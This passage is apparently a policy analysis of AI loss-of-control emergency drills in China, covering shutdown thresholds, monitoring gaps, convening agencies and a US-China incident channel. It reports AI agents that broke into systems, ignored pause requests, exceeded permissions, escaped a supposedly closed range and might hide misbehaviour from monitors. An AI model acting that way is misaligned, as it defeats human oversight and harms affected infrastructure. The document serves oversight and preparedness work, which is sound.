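- If an AI system had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks.

Preparing for a fight with China would have made it very hard to get China's help, so a wrong guess in the first few hours could have ruined the right response. Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

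The participants then realized they weren't sure which systems were most at risk, whether the government could shut them down, or what a shutdown would do to the economy. They wanted a list of infrastructure to disconnect, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and communications that a rogue system could not have compromised. They also wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis. In the two runs where public messaging came up, some participants thought citizens might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared this would wreck equipment the country needed.

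Chinese organisers could reverse the roles in the scenario. Power fails in two provinces, early evidence points to American servers, and a military adviser recommends an immediate response. Six hours later an American company calls to say the agents may be its own, but the officials have no agreed way to check. Evaluators would look at whether officials took any step in those six hours that they could not undo.

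### How much a small game can prove

Fifty people took part in RAND's four runs, but only 17 were current or former government officials. The third group had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. RAND chose participants partly for their knowledge of or interest in AI. Provincial officials who have never thought about a rogue AI system might respond quite differently, and would probably take longer to believe in one.

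Later exercises have been larger. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026), a companion study to *Robot Insurgency*, reports on ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus. That scenario involves misuse rather than loss of control, but it shows that a two-hour format can reach many more people without much expense.

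Small games are a good way to find gaps, and a single game can be enough. If seven former senior officials and ten of their staff can't say who would order a data centre to shut down, the country probably has no well-known procedure for it.

Such games are much weaker evidence about how often people would make a particular choice. If only half of all possible groups would ask for a back channel to China, four groups chosen at random would still all ask for one 1 time in 16, and RAND did not choose its groups at random. The groups also all played nearly the same scenario, and in the second half they learned that AI agents were responsible. Their agreement on what to do next is therefore little evidence of whether they would have identified the cause themselves.

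A discussion also can't show whether a measure would work. Participants can quickly agree to isolate a data centre, but the engineers may need five hours to do it and may find that a hospital's records were in the same building. Smith and colleagues present their findings as an initial view and plan to repeat the game with better response options. Some of those options should first go through a technical test, so that players know how long each one takes.

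### When to switch off

Suppose a Chinese cloud company sees signs that an AI system on its computers is out of control. Shutting down the affected region would cost its customers 200 million yuan. If the danger is real, doing nothing would result in 20 billion yuan of harm, and an immediate shutdown would prevent 80 per cent of it.

Call the harm *H*, the cost of shutting down *C*, the share of harm prevented *e*, and the probability that the danger is real *p*. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pH*. Shutting down costs *C* for certain, plus the harm it fails to prevent, *p*(1 − *e*)*H*. Shutting down is therefore cheaper when:

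*p* > *C* / (*eH*)

With these figures, the company should act if the probability is above 200 million / (0.8 × 20 billion), or 1.25 per cent. It should switch off even though the alarm is very probably false.

Delay changes the answer. If the company waits until a shutdown would prevent only 20 per cent of the harm, the threshold rises to 5 per cent. Suppose its experts put the probability at 3 per cent:

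| Choice | Expected cost in yuan |
|---|---:|
| Do nothing | 600 million |
| Shut down now | 320 million |
| Shut down after the delay, whatever the evidence | 680 million |
| Use the delay to find out for certain, then shut down only if the danger is real | 486 million |

At a probability of 3 per cent, shutting down is the right choice at first but becomes the wrong one later, even though nobody has learned anything reassuring in the meantime. Waiting to investigate is worse than shutting down immediately, even if the investigation gives a perfect answer. With these figures, investigating first makes sense only when the probability is below about 1.6 per cent. Managers tend to treat waiting as the cautious option, and a drill could show them what they lose by waiting.

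Deciding to stop an agent can take longer than detecting a problem. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a separate OpenAI case in which monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the agent two and a half hours after that. There may have been good reasons for the delay, and the agent may have posed little danger. A drill should record whether people spend such a delay studying the evidence, looking for somebody with authority, or arguing about the cost.

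The formula leaves out the effect of false alarms, among other things. If a company acts whenever the probability is exactly 1.25 per cent, about 79 of every 80 shutdowns will be unnecessary. The company still breaks even, since 80 shutdowns cost 16 billion yuan and the one real case saves 16 billion. But after the tenth false alarm, customers will have moved to another provider, and staff will have started asking for one more check before they act, which lowers *e* the next time.

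The probability is also little more than a guess. Fire officers can estimate how often an alarm means a fire because they have answered thousands of alarms, but hardly anyone has seen a real loss of control. Experts who say 3 per cent might equally say 1 or 10. The harm is just as uncertain. The threshold for immediate action rises to 12.5 per cent if *H* is 2 billion yuan and falls to 0.125 per cent if *H* is 200 billion. Organisers should have participants write down their estimates separately before discussing them. If the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, the group has to decide whether it would rather risk acting unnecessarily or waiting too long.

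A single total in yuan also doesn't show who bears the losses. A shutdown hurts the cloud company's customers, some of which may be hospitals, while leaving the system running may hurt people with no connection to the company. Managers need to know beforehand whether the state will compensate a company that shuts down in good faith and turns out to be wrong. Otherwise, the company will weigh its own losses more heavily than everyone else's.

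Partial measures often make the choice easier. Suppose pausing only the suspicious jobs costs 2 million yuan and would prevent 30 per cent of the harm. The threshold for pausing them is then about 0.03 per cent, so the company should do so almost at once and consider the larger shutdown while the jobs are paused.

Gruetzemacher suggests setting the threshold for each class of measure at roughly the damage the measure would cause. That scale is right, but planners should apply it to the harm they expect. If they wait until the damage already done reaches 200 million yuan, most of the harm a shutdown could have prevented may already have happened. TC260's emergency guide has the same weakness.

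### What can stand in for the AI system?

Organisers can't responsibly use an AI system that might really escape control, because the drill could cause a real emergency. OpenAI's incident started in a test on isolated computers with some safeguards deliberately reduced. Organisers therefore need a substitute, but participants will learn something slightly wrong from any substitute.

A human role-player is safe and can surprise the participants. But one person types at human speed and does one thing at a time, unlike 700 agents sharing their discoveries. People also have familiar motives. Some of RAND's participants wanted to understand the rogue agent's psychology so they could communicate with it, but it never replied in the scenario. A role-player who answers messages would teach officials to negotiate, so the role-player should usually stay silent.

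A scripted program can work at machine speed, and because it behaves the same way every time, teams are easy to compare. But it leaves only the traces its author thought of, so staff who practise with it may become very good at spotting only that program.

Records of a real incident contain details that nobody would have invented, such as some of OpenAI's agents getting in one another's way and ignoring requests to pause. Organisers could remove the names and dates from such records and give them to participants hour by hour. The records won't change in response to what participants do, so they suit the part of the drill before someone raises the alarm. After that, a person or a script has to respond to them.

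A real AI agent with modest abilities and a harmless task, such as moving marked files around a cyber range, would make the drill more realistic by reacting to the defenders. But a supposedly closed range may not be closed, as Anthropic found, so the realism probably isn't worth the risk in a first drill.

These substitutes could also make detection look too easy. Rein notes that AI systems are still fairly bad at hiding what they do, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning. Future systems may leave less evidence. Rein argues that companies should protect their logging and monitoring tools as carefully as any other critical security system, and should not automatically trust records that an AI system could influence. One version of the drill should therefore include an incorrect record. Participants pass if they check it against a source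 the AI system could not have influenced.

### Monitoring that misses something

Most drills supply participants with accurate alarms. A review of Anthropic's safety claims shows why a loss-of-control drill should not.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims that nobody had given them. The argument relied partly on monitoring what the models did inside the company, some of it after the event. The report also said the argument might be wrong, because the models might be better at acting covertly, or might recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believed.

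Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument for METR that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave much less credit to safeguards and training. They judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out the danger, and they were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

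METR's review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change. During the first hours of an emergency, a regulator would probably also have to rely on the developer's own account.

The weaker the monitoring, the less reassuring it is when it detects nothing. Suppose the cloud company's experts put the probability of real danger at 3 per cent before they check the monitoring, which then shows nothing. If it would catch 80 per cent of real cases, the probability falls to about 0.6 per cent, well below the 1.25 per cent threshold for an immediate shutdown. If it would catch only 40 per cent, the probability falls to about 1.8 per cent, and the company should still shut down. The company sees the same result in both cases, so the right decision depends on how much the monitoring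 misses, a figure that METR's reviewers doubted anyone knew.

Organisers can easily build this into a drill by placing ten harmless signs of trouble in the records and letting the monitoring display six, without telling participants either number. Evaluators then note whether anyone asks what the monitoring doesn't cover, and whether anyone checks a separate source, such as the network operator's traffic records or an unexpectedly large cloud bill. Organisers should also run a version in which the monitoring shows no trouble because there is none, or participants will learn to distrust it whenever it is quiet.

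In the drill, the developer's representative should be an engineer who sincerely but mistakenly tells the regulator that the monitoring has found no problems and the model is behaving normally. A regulator who expects a lie will look for signs of dishonesty and find none. The regulator would learn more by asking how often the monitoring has missed test cases planted by someone outside the team.

### Switching back on

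A drill that ends when the system stops would leave out OpenAI's most damaging mistake, which was resuming testing in July before anyone understood what had happened. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting in a restricted "safe mode" while investigators check whether the threat is gone.

The second day of the drill should therefore focus on the restart. The sales director reports that customers are leaving, and a hospital asks for its message-sorting service back, but investigators still can't explain one of the strange logins. Participants have to decide whether to restore the whole service, restore part of it with closer monitoring, or keep it off for another day at a cost of millions of yuan.

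The organisers will have left one harmless test account active on another company's server. If the participants restart without finding it, the organisers will present them with another overloaded server on the third morning.

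## Who would run AI drills, on which systems, and with what incentives?

Drill organizers would need permission to hide a test account on a company's server or to order a cloud provider to shut down part of its service. In China, several agencies share the power to authorize such actions, and the most powerful ones know less about AI models than some of the others.

### Choosing the convener

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the specialists who can judge whether a model is dangerous often lack the authority to give orders, while the officials who have it often can't test a model. The paper is about diplomacy, and it finds the same gap in Washington. In an emergency the gap would delay the response, and a drill could measure how long it takes an official to act after a specialist recognises the danger.

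The entries on bias below are inferences from each body's job.

| Convener | Power over AI developers | Power over cloud providers | Power over infrastructure operators | Technical access | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPS | Inspects registered models and services | Enforces the multi-level protection system | Can approve attacks on their networks and fine them | Strong on networks, weaker on models | Looks for a culprit or a broken rule |
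| CAC with CNCERT | Registers public AI services | Receives incident reports | Coordinates their drills | Security assessments, CNCERT's threat monitoring and model tests | Attention to content; reluctance to embarrass services it has cleared |
| Industry ministry | Industrial policy and standards | Regulates telecommunications, influences computing infrastructure | Mainly telecommunications and manufacturing | CAICT's model tests, a vulnerability database | Protects an industry it promotes |
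| Emergency management ministry | No special power | No special power | Coordinates emergency plans | Little | Physical disasters and drills that go to plan |
| Joint body | Whatever its members bring | Whatever its members bring | Whatever its members bring | Potentially the best, if members share | Compromise, with nobody answerable for a bad result |

The MPS has the most experience of live attacks and has already begun inspecting AI companies. On 6 December 2026 its cybersecurity bureau described a year of police inspections of registered models and services, in a statement carried by the business news site 每经网. It found that most operators had concentrated on stopping their models from producing the wrong content, and had no verifiable control over how people used the output or where the data went. This shows that the police look beyond content, but their habits would suit a loss-of-control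 incident less well, since there may be no culprit.

The bureau also said that registering a model is an entry procedure and not proof of security. That is correct, but the CAC would find this harder to demonstrate, because a registered service that failed badly in a drill would raise questions about the CAC's own assessment. However, the CAC's warnings would probably reach the leadership fast. Asia Society points out that Cai Qi, in effect Xi Jinping's chief of staff, holds a position on the Party commission above the CAC.

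The industry ministry could bring in the cloud companies, and telecommunications regulators have experience from Shanghai's Panshi exercise. Asia Society's survey of the agencies that matter for AI doesn't include the emergency management ministry, which would matter a great deal if an AI incident cut off a city's water.

Whoever would be in charge in a real emergency should probably run the drills, because a drill run by anyone else would rehearse the wrong chain of command. For now that is most likely the CAC, which coordinates the response to cybersecurity incidents. The MPS should supply and supervise the attackers, and the emergency management ministry should take the lead when the scenario affects hospitals or gas supplies. The agencies would form a joint body chaired by one of them, and because the CAC and the MPS have competed for years, a written order should also name the person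 who decides when they disagree.

Evaluators should come from outside these agencies. One possible source is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and research institutes launched in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that the association mainly represents China abroad and doesn't test models itself. Some of its members do, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The association couldn't convene the drill because it can't compel companies to do anything. If it lent evaluators from CAICT, they would have to avoid evaluating any model that CAICT had certified.

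### Which features of Huwang would work for AI

Participation should stay compulsory, but for fewer organisations. If AI drills were voluntary, companies that expected to do badly would stay away. An AI developer may not legally count as an infrastructure operator with a duty to hold drills, so regulators could attach that duty to the registration of a public AI service. They should start with the largest developers and cloud companies and test them thoroughly. Pudong's police can't do that with 16 attackers and 140 organisations. Companies that build services on somebody else's model should take turns participating. The police bureau already treats such a company as a separate service provider that can't rely on the model developer's registration.

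Outside attackers are worth keeping for the cyber part of a drill, because a company's own staff share its blind spots. These attackers need tighter limits at an AI company, where the most valuable thing to steal may be the model's parameters, and a team from a rival developer should not have access to them. Some of the attackers should also specialize in testing models, since someone who is good at breaking into networks may know little about how an AI agent goes wrong.

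Outsiders can examine a model under secure conditions. According to Asia Society, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret environment since April 2024. Chinese testing institutes do not appear to have a similar arrangement with the police. For a loss-of-control scenario, organisers would need planted traces more than they would need attackers.

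The use of working systems is the part of China's exercises that most needs changing for AI drills. Organisers should use the real telephones, duty rosters and reporting platforms, but run any AI agent on a cyber range. Hu Naying, who works on AI safety governance at CAICT, reports in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026) that when the institute tried to reproduce recent incidents, some leading models exceeded their permissions and attacked real systems under certain test conditions. Hu adds that writing "no internet access" in a model's instructions does not replace isolating the network.

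The off switch is an exception, and organisers should test the real one. A cloud company could shut down a small, backed-up part of its service on a quiet night, then record how long the shutdown took and what else stopped working, which a replica might not show.

Huwang's scoring would work badly for AI drills. It rewards attackers for what they reach, and a patient tester can usually get a model to do something it shouldn't, so a similar rule would award many points without revealing much. A quota like Pudong's 21 top-grade reports would make this worse. AI drills should instead score response times and whether repairs last. Ranking the participants would make little sense, since a developer of open-weight models can't take some of the actions a hosted service can.

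Organisers should keep attack routes and dangerous instructions secret, as Huwang does, but share the general lessons. When a drill exposes a weakness that other developers' systems may also have, those developers need to hear about it within days. Organisers could also publish a yearly summary like the Pentagon's. They could give the developer of a risky model a deadline for the repair and name the product if the developer missed it, whereas CAICT mostly withheld such names in 2025.

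Follow-up inspection should be stricter than in Huwang because models change often. A firewall usually stays repaired until somebody alters it, whereas a new version of a model may bring back behaviour the developer thought it had removed. Hu's article for Xinhua recommends a cycle of testing, feedback, repair and retesting. It also calls for a new assessment after a major update, or when a model gets new tools or wider permissions. A company's drill result should expire when any of these changes happens.

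### Penalties or no-blame review

A company that expects a fine for every weakness will prepare hard for a drill and say as little as possible afterwards. China's police tend to favour penalties. In its December statement, the MPS bureau complained that some companies buy security equipment and never use it. It warned that if a company can't prove it has carried out a rule, inspectors may treat the rule as evidence of poor management.

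Requiring companies to prove that they have practised their emergency plans would help where nobody has opened the plan since it was approved. But the safest proof for a company is a record of a drill that went well. A record showing that the night shift took three hours to work out how to shut the system down would also prove that the drill took place, but an inspector could punish the company for the delay.

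The temptation to hide a weakness can be put in numbers. Suppose the weakness carries a fine *F*, hiding it carries an extra fine *G*, and the probability that inspectors find it anyway is *q*. Reporting the weakness costs *F*. Hiding it costs *q*(*F* + *G*) on average, which is cheaper when:

*q* < *F* / (*F* + *G*)

Suppose a regulator fines companies 1 million yuan for a weakness and another 4 million for hiding it. A company then saves money, on average, by hiding any weakness with less than a 20 per cent chance of being discovered. If the regulator waives the first fine for companies that report promptly, and reporting costs, say, 200,000 yuan in staff time and embarrassment, hiding saves money only when the chance of discovery is below 4 per cent. The waiver reduces the incentive to hide weaknesses without higher fines or more inspectors.

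No-blame review can fail in a different way, when managers agree with every finding and then do nothing. This could happen to Cyber Storm's frank findings because no federal system tracks them.

A mixed design would forgive mistakes and punish people for hiding or ignoring them:

| What happens | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Staff make a mistake during a drill | No penalty |
| The company reports a weakness or near miss within 72 hours | No fine, but a deadline for the repair |
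| The company misses the deadline or fails the retest | A fine, and another retest at its own expense |
| The company refuses to take part, deletes records or obtains the secret scenario in advance | A large fine and a public notice |
| The drill reveals a crime or an immediate danger to the public | Organisers tell the authorities at once |

It would be hard to get anyone to believe the promise. Evaluators would have to keep the raw records of a drill away from inspectors, which is difficult when the police supply the attackers. Police also report each locality's cybersecurity results to Party committees, so the head of a state-owned company could lose a promotion over a bad drill even if nobody imposed a penalty. The protection would have to cover those reports too, for example by giving results for a whole sector instead of each company. Even then, one well-known case of a manager punished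 for honesty would destroy much of the trust in the promise.

### What ten clean exercises prove

Suppose a company has come through ten exercises without a failure. If the exercises are independent and alike, and the company fails each one with probability *p*, the chance of ten clean results is (1 − *p*)^10. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that the record can't rule out at 95 per cent confidence:

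*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

In other words, a company that fails about one time in four still has a 5 per cent chance of a perfect record after ten exercises. One that fails one time in ten has a 35 per cent chance of it. More exercises help only slowly:

| Exercises without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
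| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With one national exercise a year, a company would have to pass every exercise for almost 300 years to show that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time.

We learn less than this from real exercises, because they are neither independent nor alike. The same contractor may defend the company each year, against attackers who use familiar methods on dates everyone roughly knows. If ten exercises amount to two different tests held five times each, they provide closer to two independent results than ten, and a failure rate of up to 78 per cent remains possible.

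The calculation also assumes that the next emergency will resemble the exercises. A gas company that has held off ten teams of people has no results against 700 cooperating AI agents, so the number of relevant exercises is zero and the formula can't rule anything out. A record can also go out of date unnoticed, because the company may have replaced its AI model twice since the last drill.

A failure is much more informative than a pass, because a single failure proves that a weakness exists and usually shows where to start looking. If every participant passes, organisers should make the next drill harder.

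### The state of talks with the United States

In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which use different names for the technology. The American statement refers to "SI incidents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI.

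US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi met Trump in Shenzhen nine days later and called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, as Xiong (2026) reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. Bessent said the presidents agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

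Much of the practical detail is missing. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. 华尔街见闻 reports that a journalist asked China's foreign ministry in October when the dialogue would first meet. The spokesperson suggested asking "the competent department", without naming one. Neither government appears to have published the results of the round they planned for November.

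They may also disagree about how binding the channel should be. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* for fixed rules on which incidents to report and how fast, with consequences for a side that doesn't comply. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, prefer a voluntary channel limited to technical facts. Governments are more likely to accept a voluntary channel, but they can also easily ignore it, as happened with earlier hotlines. Calls went unanswered after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. A call on the two militaries' telephone link requires 48 hours' notice.

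### A contact drill

The cheapest joint exercise would simply test whether the channel works. It could go like this:

1. The two governments agree on a month, but not on the day or hour.
2. One of them sends a message, clearly marked as an exercise, saying that AI agents from a company on its territory may have entered the other country's water systems. It includes three invented network addresses.
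3. The duty officer who receives the message checks that it is genuine and finds a technical specialist.
4. The specialist asks a question, and a specialist on the other side answers it.
5. The receiving government passes the addresses to a test operator, which blocks them and stops the clock.

The governments would swap roles a few months later. If the message waited two days for a translator, the governments could fix the delay before a real emergency. Regular drills would also keep the channel in use, which Elmgren and Koh consider essential. They suggest that China's foreign ministry or the CAC could host its end, preferably with the CAC's technical staff close at hand.

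Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue in which the two countries would agree on definitions, share information regularly, set procedures for reporting incidents, and review those incidents afterwards. They model it on the two militaries' talks about safety at sea, which survived because the meetings were regular and the subject was narrow. A contact drill would give the participants something concrete to review.

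The two governments could also play the same scenario separately and exchange only their severity grades and the time of each decision. If Beijing graded an incident as minor and Washington graded it as a national emergency, both would want to know why before a real incident occurred. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* argues that the two countries can agree to test AI systems used in military decisions without sharing model parameters, source code or classified data. A shared scenario could follow the same limits.

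Foreign observers could attend tabletop exercises, where there is little to steal. An invitation from a United Nations body would probably suit Beijing best. According to Xinhua's Japanese service, a foreign ministry spokesman said in September that China wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance but was also willing to talk to Washington. China already takes part in the international nuclear exercise ConvEx-3 on similar terms.

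Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent wars, has suggested adding joint crisis simulations to US-China defence talks. These simulations would help with military AI, but China cancelled several military dialogues after the US politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. Drills between civilian agencies are more likely to continue through the next dispute.

### The case for foreign participation, and the objections

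AI incidents and the help for them both cross borders easily. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it first tried commercial closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it. It then ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. *从一次"救场"看AI安全治理之道* (孙, 2026) presents this as an argument for openness and cooperation. That argument serves the interests of its publisher, a state news agency in the country that makes the strongest open models. Still, responders in any country should find out before an emergency whether their AI tools' safeguards will stop them from analyzing an attacker's code.

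The objection about secrets is strong. A foreign government that learns how long China needs to isolate a data centre also learns how long an attack on it could last. Requests for access to models are sensitive on both sides. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a model's safety without access to it, but Asia Society notes that Washington can easily read this as pressure to hand over technology. Beijing suspects that American developers, who work closely with their government, are becoming part of the security state. A contact drill avoids most of these problems because it reveals little except how well the duty officers do their jobs.

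In a live attack, each side would see the other's methods and could reuse them, so foreign teams should stay out of any live-fire part of a drill, even on a cyber range.

Distrust is the hardest objection to answer. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes accusations of AI theft alongside the talks, and Bessent praised the military agreement and spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models in the same interview. A more specific worry is that a government could attack deliberately and then use the channel to claim that one of its companies had lost control of an AI system.

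Drills can teach officials to act before they know whether such a message is true, but not how to tell whether it is. The network addresses in the message are useful even if the sender is lying, provided that somebody checks them before blocking anything important. Elmgren and Koh would keep arguments about responsibility off the channel. In its own rehearsals, each government could include a message with a false explanation and one address that would be harmful to block, perhaps a hospital's, to see whether the duty officer blocks it without checking.
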